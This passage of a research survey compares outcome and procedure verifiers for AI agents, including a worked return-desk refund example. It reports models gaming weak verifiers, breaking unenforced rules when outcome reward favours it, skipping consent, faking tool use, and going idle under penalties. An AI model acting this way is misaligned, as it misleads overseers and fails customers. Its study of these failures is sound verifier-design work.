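These checks mostly encode real requirements, because people wrote the rules before any run existed and the agent receives them in its instructions. Valid alternatives can pass if the designers listed the tools those alternatives use. But the graph covers only conditions that a tool call can verify. It couldn't distinguish run B, the refund made without consent, from run A unless the shop had a tool for recording consent. In the first version's standard tests, the customer sends one request and nothing more, so the agent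 has nobody to ask.

Li and colleagues also tested models with a customer who kept pressing for forbidden actions. On healthcare tasks, GPT-4o's pass rate fell from 82% to 53%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 51% to 26%.

### Later scores, and what they say about the checks

OpenAI's o4-mini-high did best of the 18 models in the 2025 results, passing 76.1% of the cases. Its pass rate ranged from 43.6% on the library cases to 95.5% on the university cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 54.3% overall, and the small Qwen2.5-7B passed 11.3%.

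Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FM SO.P*, trained models on exercises about terminology, the order of steps and conditional rules. They report that a model with 32 billion parameters scored 48.3% after training, compared with 39.7% before. The two averages aren't quite comparable, because the first gives each field equal weight and the second gives each case equal weight. The percentages also imply a smaller set of 830 cases for the trained model. Weighting those cases equally gives about 46.5%.

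Scores rose much further in *Compile, Then Page* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which translates the benchmark's rules into a short program and shows the agent only the part it needs next. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a low-cost model, passed 92.9% of 819 cases this way, and 88.2% when its instructions contained the whole program. The 819 cases exclude a few that no model in the official results had passed. The agent had to refuse the request in 542 of the 819.

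The wording of the rules accounted for many of the earlier failures. On 125 banking cases, the same model passed 70.4% with the official text and 86.4% with the program as text. According to *Compile, Then Page*, the official text omits some of the rules' structure, such as which checks can be done in a different order. A procedure verifier should therefore test only what the agent's instructions make clear, because otherwise a failure may be due more to the instructions than to the agent.

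The study also found faults that executing the cases hadn't revealed. The official results included nine banking cases that no model had passed. These cases involved three kinds of request, and replaying them confirmed that the simulator was faulty for two.

The completeness test may be too strict. When the system guided GPT-4o-mini step by step, the model failed 64 of the 125 banking cases. In 19 of these, the final database was right and the agent had violated no condition, so only the sequence of calls failed. This model tended to go on checking conditions after it had completed the request, but the totals don't show whether that was its only fault in these 19 cases. If it was, the verifier was rejecting runs much like run D, which reads the order twice. If a required lookup was missing, the verifier was right to reject the run.

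### A task written backwards from its solution

*ToolSpace* has no rule book. It starts from more than 200,000 records of agents using tools, and links two calls if one directly followed the other and they meet one of three conditions:

- **Data:** the second call uses a value that the first returned.
- **State:** the first call changed an object, and the second reads or changes the same object.
- **Retry:** the first call failed, and a different tool then succeeded.

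A program finds these links by fixed rules, without asking a language model. Each link from call i to call j has the weight

w(i, j) = N_ij / N_i,

where N_i is the number of times call i appears in the records and N_ij is the number of times call j comes right after it. The resulting graph covers 2,042 tools.

The pipeline then takes a random walk through the graph. At each step it considers only calls whose inputs are available, picks one with probability proportional to its weight, and executes it. If the call fails, the pipeline restores the previous state and tries another. A completed walk is a chain of calls that all executed successfully.

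Next, a language model writes a task that fits the chain but doesn't name the tools or give the order of the calls. The pipeline adds its checks on the final state, snapshots and output. It then resets the environment, replays the chain and keeps the task only if every check passes.

This produced 34,376 training runs. Fine-tuning on them raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's average score on seven benchmarks from 23.0 to 41.0, and reinforcement learning on a further 653 tasks raised it to 43.2. Replacing the links with a language model's judgment of which calls belonged together lowered the score on one office automation benchmark from 45.8 to 37.8. The researchers didn't test training without the snapshot checks, so it's unclear whether the checks contributed to these gains.

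### What replaying the chain can't show

Suppose the chain at the return desk marks order 17 as returned and then credits $40 to the card. A snapshot between the two calls shows a returned order and no credit. An agent that credits the card first never produces that snapshot. The verifier should fail this agent if the shop's policy requires the status change to come first, but if the policy allows either sequence, the verifier is rejecting a valid alternative. The task description doesn't specify a sequence, so the agent can't know which one the verifier requires.

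Without a policy, the pipeline can't determine whether one call really depends on another. A data link is the best evidence of a real dependency, since an agent can't use a card number before finding it, but another tool might supply the same number. A state link shows only that two calls affected the same object, not that they had to happen in that order.

Replay doesn't help. Let A be the set of runs that a verifier accepts, and ω the original chain. Replaying the chain tests only whether

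ω ∈ A.

This is true whether A contains every possible run or only ω, and the chain will always pass a check copied from it.

Selecting tasks for reinforcement learning could make the problem worse. *ToolSpace* kept only tasks that the model solved once or twice in 16 attempts, to ensure they were hard but possible. A task also looks hard if its verifier rejects most valid routes, so this filter could favour overly strict checks.

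The researchers had three doctoral-level experts review each task and its verification script in two new benchmarks built with the same pipeline. At least two experts approved each of the 398 tasks in the final versions. The paper describes no such review of the training tasks and no test of how often the verifiers reject valid alternatives.

### Conditions written without sight of the solution

*SciHorizon-ELAB* (Qin, Qin et al., 2026) generates tasks for simulated laboratory robots from written protocols, such as instructions for heating a beaker. A language model first divides the protocol into ordered steps, and the pipeline builds the scene. One model then writes the robot's program using a library of 30 basic skills. Separately, a second model writes a success condition for each step without seeing the program, so the conditions can't copy its incidental details, such as the side from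 which the robot grips the beaker.

The pipeline runs the program in a physics simulator. At the end of each step, a verifier tests that step's condition, and the conditions must come true in the protocol's order. Some conditions concern timing, such as that the robot must not touch a vessel before the lamp is lit. The verifier tests these over a stretch of the run. A model also reviews images from every step to judge what the simulator's measurements don't capture. The pipeline accepts a task only if the code loads, the program runs, all the conditions hold and the model approves the images.

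The researchers made 300 tasks this way from 51 laboratory procedures. In an audit of 100 candidate tasks, 58 passed at the first attempt and 23 more passed after an automatic rerun or correction of the scene. The other 19 each needed one to two minutes of a person's help. All 100 used objects and operations already in the system. The audit measures how often tasks pass the pipeline's own checks, not how often the resulting verifiers give the right verdict. The pipeline runs only a program meant to succeed, so it never tests whether the conditions would reject a bad run.

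Writing the conditions separately keeps the verifier from requiring the generator's particular sequence of actions, but the verifier still enforces the order in which the protocol's author listed the steps. People number steps even when their order doesn't matter. If a protocol lists labeling a tube before filling a beaker, the verifier requires that order. A partial order would avoid this, but someone who understands the experiment would have to decide which steps depend on each other. Both models also work from the same list of steps, so a mistake in it can affect both the program and the conditions. Only the visual reviewer, which sees the original protocol, might detect the mistake.

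The ordered conditions show where a robot goes wrong. In a four-step task that involved carrying and mixing, the highest rate of full completion among three robot-control models was 3.3% of runs, while the highest average share of steps completed was 42.5%.

Other tasks require the robot to wait until a person has lit a lamp or added material to a vessel. Neither of the two control models tested ever moved too early, so both would have scored perfectly on a check for early movement alone, but they finished the task in at most 16.7% of runs.

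### Searching for runs that the checks get wrong

*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses the problem of checks that are too strict or too lax. Its pipeline starts from a manual written for people. A language model reads part of the manual, invents a concrete case and writes a set of checks C = {c_1, …, c_n} on the agent's tool calls. In a separate step, the model writes W, a formal description of when the manual allows each call and what the call changes.

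The pipeline doesn't assume that either C or W is correct. It uses a *solver*, a program that searches for an example satisfying a set of logical conditions, to find runs on which they disagree. There are two searches, shown here in simplified form:

- C ∧ ¬W finds a run that passes every check but breaks the formal description. The checks may be too weak.
- W ∧ (every check except c_j) ∧ ¬c_j finds a run that fits the description and fails only c_j. That check may be too strict.

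At the return desk, a check that the agent reads the order exactly once would fail run D, although the policy allows a second reading. The second search could find that run even if no agent had produced it. If the shop logged consent as a tool call and the checks didn't test for it, the first search could find run B. A language model then examines the disagreement and decides which side of it to repair.

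The pipeline generated 703 cases in six fields, and 285 survived. Anand and colleagues read all the cases that passed the automatic screening. They found none in which the checks and the description shared a misreading, although GPT-5.4 had written both. They removed a few for other faults, such as requiring exact wording in a tool's input.

The solver is limited to runs of up to 16 steps, and the checks can't cover what the agent tells the customer. Within those limits, the method searches for valid runs that a check would reject and invalid runs that the checks would accept, which a replay can't do.

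### A procedure verifier for the return desk

The verifier and test set below combine these ideas. None of the cited papers contains them, and they have not been tested on real agents.

Suppose the shop adds two details to its policy. The agent must look up the original card as well as the order, in whichever sequence it likes, and must leave the order unchanged if the customer declines the refund. The procedure verifier then needs five rules:

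1. The agent authenticates the customer before looking anything up.
2. It reads the order before stating an amount, and looks up the card before issuing a refund.
3. If it issues a refund, the customer has already agreed to that amount for that order.
4. It issues at most one refund, and only to the original card.
5. If the customer agrees, the agent goes on to issue the refund.

A program can apply all five to a log of events, which must come from the environment, not from the agent. The only event that is hard to label is the customer's agreement, which needs either a confirmation button or a model judge.

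The test set has five runs. Runs A and B are the earlier runs with the card lookup added, and F, G and H are new.

| Run | What happens | Outcome check | Procedure check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The agent reads the order, looks up the card, gets a yes and refunds $40 | pass | pass |
| F | As in A, but the agent looks up the card before reading the order | pass | pass |
| B | As in A, but the agent never asks for a yes | pass | fail |
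| G | As in A, but the refund tool reports success and no money arrives | fail | pass |
| H | The customer hears the amount and declines, and the agent changes nothing | pass | pass |

Run H uses a different task, in which the simulated customer has instructions to decline, so the correct final state is an unchanged database. Rules 3 and 5 never apply, so the verifier should report them as untriggered.

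The next table shows how six faulty procedure verifiers would judge the same runs. Wrong verdicts are in bold.

| Procedure verifier | A | F | B | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Passes everything | pass | pass | **pass** | pass | pass |
| Requires the order lookup before the card lookup | pass | **fail** | fail | pass | pass |
| Applies the rules but also requires the right final state | pass | pass | fail | **fail** | pass |
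| Requires a yes and a refund in every run | pass | pass | fail | pass | **fail** |
| Compares the tool calls with those in run A | pass | **fail** | **pass** | pass | **fail** |
| Looks only at the final state | pass | pass | **pass** | **fail** | pass |

All six faulty verifiers pass run A, so a pipeline that replayed only its reference solution would keep them all. The first four each make a single mistake, and each mistake shows up in a different run, so removing run F, B, G or H from the set would let one of these verifiers through.

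Run G shows why the two verdicts should stay separate. The agent followed the policy, and the payment software failed. A combined verdict would count the run as the agent's failure, and training on that verdict might discourage the agent from following the procedure.

### Making and extending the test set

The developer should execute these runs rather than edit traces by hand, because an edited trace may contain tool results that the environment would never return. A script can play the agent. For run B, the script skips the question and keeps everything else the same, including the closing message. The developer then confirms that A and B end in the same state, so that only the missing consent can explain a difference in the procedure verdict. For run G, the refund tool returns its usual message without recording a credit.

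Five runs aren't enough to test all five rules. In a mutation test like the one in VerifierBench's audit, deleting rule 3 would change the verdict on run B, but deleting any other rule would change nothing. Each of the other four needs a run that breaks it alone:

- **Rule 1:** the agent reads the order before authenticating the customer.
- **Rule 2:** it quotes $40 before reading the order, and the figure happens to be right.
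- **Rule 4:** it sends the money to a gift card, as in run C.
- **Rule 5:** it gets the yes and never issues the refund, as in run E.

The label for consent needs its own tests. In one run, the customer should consent by saying "please go ahead", which a search for "yes" would miss. In another, the customer could say "yes" only when asked whether this is the right order, which shouldn't count as consent.

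Someone who knows the policy should set the expected verdicts before seeing the verifier. If the same model writes the rules and the expected verdicts, it might treat the customer's first request as consent and label run B a pass. A requirement library like the one in *Veritas* can suggest rules the author forgot, but a person still has to decide whether the shop's policy includes them.

Most of this work is needed once per policy, not once per task. The first version of SOPBench used 92 constraints for its 663 cases. A shop could also reuse its rules and most of its test runs when it generates new orders and customers. Each new task needs its own expected final state, but it needs new procedure tests only if it involves a rule, or a combination of rules, that the existing runs don't cover.

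## What do models learn when only outcomes are rewarded?

A false pass in a test makes an agent's score too high. In training, it also gives the agent a faulty run to imitate. The harm depends largely on whether breaking a rule makes a pass more likely.

### Why a passing run teaches its violations

Training with a 0/1 reward reinforces every action in a passing run, as the Self-Challenging objective showed. GRPO also assigns a run's credit to all its actions, including any violations the verifier missed.

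Figures from CXBench suggest that such violations could be common in training data. The calculation is hypothetical, because Yu and colleagues didn't train an agent on these runs. If a developer used the 582 runs that passed the outcome check as training data, 466 of them (80%) would contain a procedural failure. If the developer first removed the runs that broke the fixed rules, 74% of the rest would still violate the model judge's checklist. Keeping only runs that passed both the outcome and procedure checks would leave 116 examples, 3 of them from healthcare.

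A high share of violations in the data doesn't mean that training will raise the agent's violation rate. Suppose the agent skips the consent question in a share x of its runs. Its runs pass with probability p_skip when it skips the question and p_ask when it asks. Among the passing runs, the share that skip the question is

x′ = x · p_skip / (x · p_skip + (1 − x) · p_ask).

If the two probabilities are equal, x′ = x, so the bad habit is as common among the passing runs as among all runs. If skipping the question makes a pass more likely, perhaps because some conversations end before a customer answers, the habit is more common among the passing runs. With x = 20%, p_skip = 0.9 and p_ask = 0.6, its share rises to 27%. An agent that copied its passing runs exactly in each round would skip the question about 65% of the time after five rounds. If skipping makes a pass less likely, the share falls,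 even though nothing checks the procedure.

### When the outcome verdict is wrong

The clearest evidence of harm comes from verifiers that accept wrong results. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) uses logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes the trains' cars and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model must find a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car".

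An ordinary verifier tests whether the answer gives every train the right label. A model can pass this test by listing the eastbound trains by name instead of finding a rule. To catch this, the researchers rename the trains and cars and test the same answer again, which breaks a list of names but not a rule about red cars.

They trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B, an open model, for about 500 steps, rewarding one with the ordinary verifier and the other with the renaming test. The first copy's scores on both checks rose together until around step 250. Its ordinary score then kept climbing while its renaming score levelled off, leaving a gap of about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale by the end. The second copy never developed a gap. Since only the verifier differed, this is good evidence that the weak check caused the shortcut, though the experiment covers one kind of puzzle and one small model.

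Some finished models take the same shortcut. GPT-5 mini took it on more than 80 of 1,000 puzzles at high reasoning effort and on none at low effort. Olmo-3 32B never took it, while Olmo-3.1 32B, which was trained with more reinforcement learning, took it 13 times.

False acceptances that occur naturally in a test suite did much less harm. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) ran a *preregistered* experiment, fixing the main hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. Zhang trained a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 short Python tasks from the MBPP benchmark. The reward came from MBPP's own tests in one version, about three per task, and from a separate set of about 105 generated tests per task in the other. Each version had five training runs of 400 steps.

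Training with the weak tests had no detectable effect on the model's average performance on new tasks, though it inflated the reward during training by 8.4 points. The model trained with the larger test set scored 0.20 percentage points higher on new tasks, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 points. Zhang had decided in advance to accept any gap below 1.5 points. Two other small models also stayed within that limit.

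The weak tests rewarded 2,821 programs that failed the larger set. Zhang confirmed errors in 48% of these false acceptances, and most of the others had failed for reasons such as a fault in the larger set itself. The share of false acceptances among rewarded programs didn't grow during training, even in a follow-up twice as long. Untrained models also produced many of the same wrong outputs. Zhang concludes that the reward selected mistakes the model already made and didn't teach it to exploit the tests.

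The two experiments may have had different results because only the train puzzles offered a general trick. Listing the trains by name works on every puzzle, while each weak Python test accepts a different set of wrong programs. But the models and tasks also differed, and neither experiment tested this explanation.

An agent can also learn to exploit a model judge, as happened when Froger and colleagues trained an agent against an early version of the Gaia2 verifier. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) reports a similar failure in software-repair tasks whose reward came from published test reports. The reported score rose almost to its maximum while the agent did less real repair work.

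### When the result is right but the agent breaks a rule

Evidence about violations that the outcome verifier can't detect is more limited. It comes mainly from three studies published in 2026, which mostly used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Training increased violations in one study, did not remove them in another, and reduced them slightly in the third.

In Shen's main experiment, an agent can earn more reward by breaking a rule. The agent completes computing jobs with the help of an outside service. Its instructions limit how many calls it may make to the service, but the software doesn't enforce the limit. Extra calls produce more real work, so the reward measures the result accurately. Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B with and without a penalty for breaking the limit, then tested each version 48 times under a strict limit and 48 times under a looser one.

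| Training | Runs that broke the strict limit | Work done under the strict limit (maximum 1) | Work done under the looser limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 0.675 | 0.834 |
| Outcome reward | 75.0% | 0.908 | 0.999 |
| Outcome reward minus a penalty | 8.3% | 0.689 | 0.965 |

A developer who tested only under the looser limit would conclude that outcome training had simply made the agent better. Shen designed the conflict tasks to ensure that the best rule-breaking run always earned more reward than the best compliant one, so the result doesn't show how often rule-breaking earns more in ordinary training data. But even when conflict tasks made up only a quarter of the training data, the share of runs with a profitable violation reached 98% after 128 updates.

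In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) studied rules that don't affect task success, such as reading a record before changing it, in tasks that imitate system administration and customer service. Agents trained only on outcomes learned to complete the tasks but broke a rule in nearly every run. Nearly all runs also contained violations at the start of training, so the result shows that outcome rewards leave such habits in place, not that they create them. When Li and Shi also rewarded compliance and penalised violations, nearly every run became free of violations and success stayed high.

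Outcome training reduced violations in the third study, *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026). The study used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the emails and other data that an agent reads. A program compared each tool call with a written security policy. Before training, 37.2% of Qwen3-8B's runs contained a forbidden call. Fine-tuning the model on its own successful runs lowered this to 30.8%, and fine-tuning it only on those that also followed the policy lowered it to 28.8%.

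The extra filter made little difference because only 71 of the 570 successful training runs (12%) contained a violation. Selecting for success had already removed most of the runs with violations. In CXBench, where most successful runs contained a violation, a compliance filter would change the training data far more.

Outcome rewards can also teach a model to check intermediate steps if doing so helps it reach the right answer. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to judge whether a solution was correct, rewarding only the final verdict. The models also got better at finding the first wrong step. The gains were smaller for agent tasks than for mathematics, because an agent may fail by omitting an action or gathering too little evidence, which leaves no clearly wrong step to find.

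Agents can also learn to take the right action for the wrong reason. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), agents trained with reinforcement learning chose tools because of superficial cues in the prompt, even when the task didn't need a tool. The effect largely disappeared when the cue matched the right tool less than about 80% of the time. Rewarding the agent for using a tool only when necessary removed the effect without lowering performance.

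### What happens when training also rewards the procedure

The direct comparisons suggest that a procedure reward can raise compliance. Whether the agent remains useful depends on the design.

Yu got the best result by training on pairs of runs. In each pair, the preferred run succeeded without a violation, and the other ended right after a forbidden call. Violations fell to 10.3% of runs, and overall success rose from 35.5% to 39.9%. But part of the improvement came from avoiding certain tools. On travel tasks that required a change, such as adding a calendar event, success fell from 64% to zero in the only training run whose results were reported separately.

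The same approach failed on τ²-bench's airline tasks. After training, the agent made no changes to the database in any of 60 runs, so it could pass only the tasks in which the database was supposed to stay the same. Its success rate fell from 40.0% to 31.7%.

When a model is penalized only for errors, the easiest way to avoid them is to attempt nothing. Li and Shi call this the *inaction trap*. When they trained a model to prove theorems with only this penalty, success fell to nearly zero in all three runs. On τ-bench's airline tasks, adding general rules such as "confirm before calling" to the outcome reward also made the agent stop acting. Rules taken from the airline's own policy avoided this, but average results were no better than with the outcome reward alone.

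Their successful method penalises the offending action, rewards the compliant one, and keeps the outcome reward. It also starts training with a few scripted demonstrations, because a reward can't reinforce something the agent never tries. In one test, an agent had to request access before writing to a protected file. It never made the request, so no combination of rewards could teach it to. A single demonstration was enough. A return-desk agent that never asks for confirmation would have the same problem.

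Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B with a reward that gave half its weight to compliance with the required procedure, a quarter to the right answer and a quarter to similarity to a reference run. On their benchmark, average compliance rose from 0.56 to 0.78 and accuracy from 13% to 57%, while the average number of tool calls fell from 50 to 9. In these tasks, following the procedure produces the answer, so the two goals don't conflict. The main results don't include a model trained on answers alone, so the contribution of the compliance reward is unclear.

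Learning to follow rules can carry over to other tasks. Shen tested the trained agents on 32 new release tasks in which the rules about evidence and approval changed partway through. Both agents did all the required work, but the agent trained with the penalty finished without a violation in 89.1% of runs, compared with 53.1% for the agent trained only on outcomes. Adding the penalty after an agent had already learned to break rules only partly corrected the behavior.

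A procedure reward also needs an accurate verifier. Li and Shi compared a fixed program with a model that judged its own runs, using the same penalties for both. The model caught every violation but also flagged about 6% of acceptable actions. Training with the program reduced violations to 0.38 per run. Agents trained with the self-judge committed 0.94 violations per run and solved no tasks.

Two earlier papers differ on whether to reward the steps. *Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers* (2025) rewards an agent for making all the tool calls a task needs. In a check of 925 runs, a model judge using this criterion agreed with human labels 75% of the time, compared with 65% when it judged the final answer. *MUA-RL* (2025) instead gives a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. It argues that agents could exploit rewards for tool-call formats and that complex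 rewards may discourage them from experimenting.

### Do agents learn to perform steps for show?

There is some evidence that agents repeat a rewarded step even when it doesn't help. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) studied models that can zoom in on part of an image, and gave them a bonus of 0.1 when they used the tool and answered correctly. The bonus increased both the gains and the harm from using the tool.

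Li and Shi rewarded a coding agent for running tests and making edits while it worked on bugs it was too weak to fix. The average number of test runs rose to 7.6 per attempt in one training run and 12.9 in another, but the agent still fixed essentially no bugs. The researchers see the extra testing as better engineering discipline, partly because careless behaviour that they penalised also became rarer. But an agent that ran tests only to collect the reward would produce similar numbers.

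Neither study shows whether an agent would follow a customer-service policy only in appearance. For example, an agent at the return desk might open order 17 because the rules require it, then ignore the information in the record. A check that only confirmed the lookup happened would still reward the agent.

### Multiplying the verdicts or adding them

A developer who has both an outcome verdict and a procedure verdict must combine them into one reward. Suppose the return desk has 20 rules of equal weight. One agent always skips the consent question but follows the other 19 rules, and it passes the outcome check 90% of the time. A second agent follows all 20 rules and passes 60% of the time. A third does nothing, so it breaks no rule and never passes.

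The procedure score can be strict, with any violation giving 0, or it can be the fraction of rules the agent followed. The table shows each agent's average reward.

| Reward | Skips the question | Asks | Does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Outcome × strict procedure score | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Average of outcome and strict procedure score | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Outcome × fraction of rules followed | 0.855 | 0.60 | 0 |
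| Average of outcome and fraction of rules followed | 0.925 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Both strict rewards are higher for the agent that asks. With the fractional score, skipping the question earns the highest reward whether the developer multiplies or adds, because breaking one rule in 20 lowers that score so little. Multiplying therefore protects an essential rule only if breaking that rule sets the procedure score to 0. *StateAlign* (2026) uses a reward of this kind, in which an agent that acts before obtaining required information gets nothing.

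Adding the outcome and procedure scores also gives the idle agent half the maximum reward. Under the strict version, an agent that passes the outcome check in 30% of its runs and follows every rule in 60% would average 0.45, less than the 0.5 it would get for doing nothing. Multiplying the scores gives an idle agent no reward.

Subtracting a penalty for any violation is another form of adding. In this example, the penalty must exceed 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 for asking to earn a higher reward than skipping. Shen derives the general condition that the penalty must exceed the gap between the best rule-breaking reward and the best compliant one.

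Multiplying strict outcome and procedure verdicts may leave few runs with any reward. In CXBench, 69% of runs passed the outcome check and 14% passed both checks. The agent learns nothing from a group of runs that all get the same reward. If every task had these average rates, that would happen in about 5% of eight-run groups with the outcome verdict alone and about 30% with the product.

Multiplying also makes the score more sensitive to the procedure verifier's mistakes. If the verifier wrongly reports one violation in an otherwise perfect run, the strict product falls from 1 to 0, while an average based on the fraction of rules followed falls only to 0.975.

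## When is it right to check only the outcome?

Every rule in a procedure verifier can wrongly fail a good run, and a reward based on the verdict then trains the agent on that mistake. Developers therefore need a reason to check a step, and many steps give them no such reason.

### The case for grading results

Most tasks can be done well in several ways, and the test writer rarely thinks of them all. In January 2026, Anthropic advised developers against requiring a specific sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers didn't anticipate. Anthropic wrote that it's often better to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took". Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, a blog post about coding agents, also advises against rigid tool sequences for complex tasks.

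Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy during a flight-booking task from τ²-bench. The model failed the test as written, but Anthropic considers its solution better for the customer. This example supports flexible grading in general more than it supports outcome checks, because the test the model failed was an outcome check.

The same model at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when it expected "96.124991…". After researchers fixed such faults and used a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%. So outcome checks can also be too strict, as many generated verifiers in VerifierBench were. *Veritas* tells models to keep every check as loose as possible. Still, a procedure check adds more conditions, and each one may rule out another valid way to do the task.

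Checking the trace also takes more work. *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Gritta, Paul and colleagues, 2026) argues for it, but the paper's model judge has to read the whole trace, and two of the runs described contained more than 400,000 and about 750,000 tokens (words or parts of words). People also had to write 133 checklist questions for 20 tasks. The best judge agreed with human labels on 95.6% of the questions about existing tasks and 98.1% of those about new ones. If its errors were independent, a 12-question checklist would still contain at least one wrong verdict about 42% of the time at the first rate and 21% at the second.

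Some written rules are also trivial. AgentPex gave an overall score of 85 out of 100 to the airline agent that correctly cancelled two duplicate bookings. Sharma and colleagues explain that the score was capped because of four minor style faults, such as telling the customer that the new itinerary made more sense. The rule against sending a message together with a tool call is hardly more important.

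### What a right answer can hide

Gritta and colleagues see three risks in grading only results:

- When a complex system fails, nobody can tell which component caused the failure.
- People may trust a plausible answer that has no valid basis, such as a reasonable medical recommendation with an invented rationale.
- Unverified information can spread into later work, as when researchers rely on a faulty literature summary.

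One proposal is for experts to write a checklist for each task and give more weight to the riskier steps. In one task, an agent had to find a particular Formula 1 race, identify the drivers over 28 who scored points in the next race, and add up those points. The checklist required the agent to use a code tool for the addition.

| Agent | Weighted compliance score | Answer | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
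| GPT-4.1 | 84 | right | Added the points without the tool |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 97 | wrong | Made a mistake in identifying the drivers |
| o3-mini | 25 | wrong | Invented the next race and pretended to run code |

GPT-4.1 lost 16 points for adding up five drivers' scores itself, although the total was right. Gritta and colleagues argue that the penalty was correct because the step it skipped was mandatory, whether or not it should have been. But an outcome check would have failed both agents that made serious mistakes and missed only this harmless fault.

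Their averages are stronger evidence. On 15 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, o3-mini answered six correctly and GPT-4.1 mini answered five, but their compliance scores averaged 44 and 70. A company that chose by accuracy alone would see almost no difference between them and might pick o3-mini, which often made up its tool use. The study is small, and the paper acknowledges that its research questions may not represent the critical work it is concerned with.

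They also recommend a safeguard that takes less work: reading the runs where accuracy and compliance disagree. The cause may be a shortcut, a bad checklist question or a valid route that nobody had thought of. Anthropic also recommends reading traces regularly, and its sample refund evaluation requires an identity check. Google's alternative to a fixed sequence is a model judge that examines the agent's steps and decides whether they solved the problem safely. Both companies reject requiring a fixed path, but a developer can follow their advice and still check for consent.

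### An older dispute about mathematics

Researchers had already debated whether to supervise a model's reasoning steps or only its final answers. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared the two on school mathematics problems. One model learned from complete solutions written by people, and another from its own solutions, filtered only by whether the final answer was right.

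The two models gave wrong answers about equally often (22.3% and 23.5%). But among solutions with the right answer, human raters found faulty reasoning in 11.4% of the first model's and 19.8% of the second's. One solution arrived at the correct number of face masks after stating that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day". The raters often disagreed, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The 19.8% would fall to 7.9% if a solution counted as faulty only when both raters found a mistake, and rise to 31.7% if one rater was enough.

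A model trained only on outcome labels can also learn to judge the steps. Uesato and colleagues trained a *reward model*, which scores solutions, to predict only whether the final answer would be right. Its predictions matched human labels of the steps more often (85%) than they matched the outcome labels (77%). The researchers suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer.

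In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) found a clearer advantage for step labels, using harder problems and about 800,000 human labels on individual steps. When a reward model trained on these labels selected one of many candidate solutions to each problem, the selected solution was correct for 78.2% of the problems. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, its selections were correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on outcomes.

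Those two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison that used the same solutions for both kinds of label. Step labels again gave better results, whatever the amount of data. They attribute this to easier *credit assignment*, which means working out which step caused a failure. Step labels show where a long solution first went wrong, while an outcome label shows only that it failed.

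They attribute the difference from the earlier study to scale. A small number of step labels performed about as well as a large number of outcome labels, and step labels became better as their number grew. They tested only how well a reward model selects solutions and did not use it to train the model that wrote the solutions. They also didn't know whether the result would hold outside mathematics.

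### When outcomes carry enough information

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, asked whether step labels have an inherent advantage or whether existing methods simply make poor use of outcome labels. In their model, a run has H steps, and each step earns a reward r*(s_h, a_h) that depends on the situation s_h and the action a_h. Process supervision shows the learner every reward. Outcome supervision shows only the total,

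R = Σ_h r*(s_h, a_h).

Their method finds the step rewards whose totals best fit n recorded runs, then uses them to predict the average total that a new agent would earn. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of this prediction is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) · √( C · log(M/δ) / n ),

where M is the number of possible reward functions that the learner considers and C measures how well the recorded runs cover the new agent's behaviour. Four times as many runs would halve this limit.

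The result depends on several conditions:

- The outcome must be the sum of the step rewards.
- The true reward function must be among those the learner considers.
- The description of each situation must include everything that affects what happens next.
- The recorded runs must include the actions that the new agent takes, in the same situations. C is the largest factor by which the new agent does any of these more often than the old one did.

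The last condition is milder than it may seem. Suppose the new agent is twice as likely as the old one to make a certain choice at each of 20 steps, and these choices don't affect which situations come next. Then C is only 2, even though the new agent is about a million (2^20) times as likely to make all 20 choices in one run. Many earlier analyses depended on the larger ratio.

Under these conditions, outcome supervision is harder than process supervision by at most a factor that grows polynomially with H. The guarantee is weaker for a language model whose situation includes the entire conversation so far, because different conversations then never lead to the same situation. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the two coverage measures are essentially the same in that case.

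Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculated that when a run's reward is the sum of its step rewards, outcome labels require about H times as many runs as step labels, where H is the number of steps in a run. But if a run succeeds only when every step is right, the number of runs needed with outcome labels can double with each added step.

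For example, suppose each of 20 steps offers two actions, only one of them right, and the recorded agent chose at random. Only about one run in a million would succeed, so almost all the outcome labels would be 0. Step labels on a single run would reveal the right action at every step. This is a worst case, since a capable model starts out choosing far better than at random.

### Steps as means and steps owed to someone

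These results concern steps that matter because they lead to a good outcome. Lightman and colleagues compared their reward models by how often the chosen solution had the right final answer. In Jia and colleagues' theorem, the agent should by definition maximise the total R. If R depends only on whether $40 reached the right card, asking the customer for consent doesn't increase it, so a learner that gives consent no value has learned R correctly.

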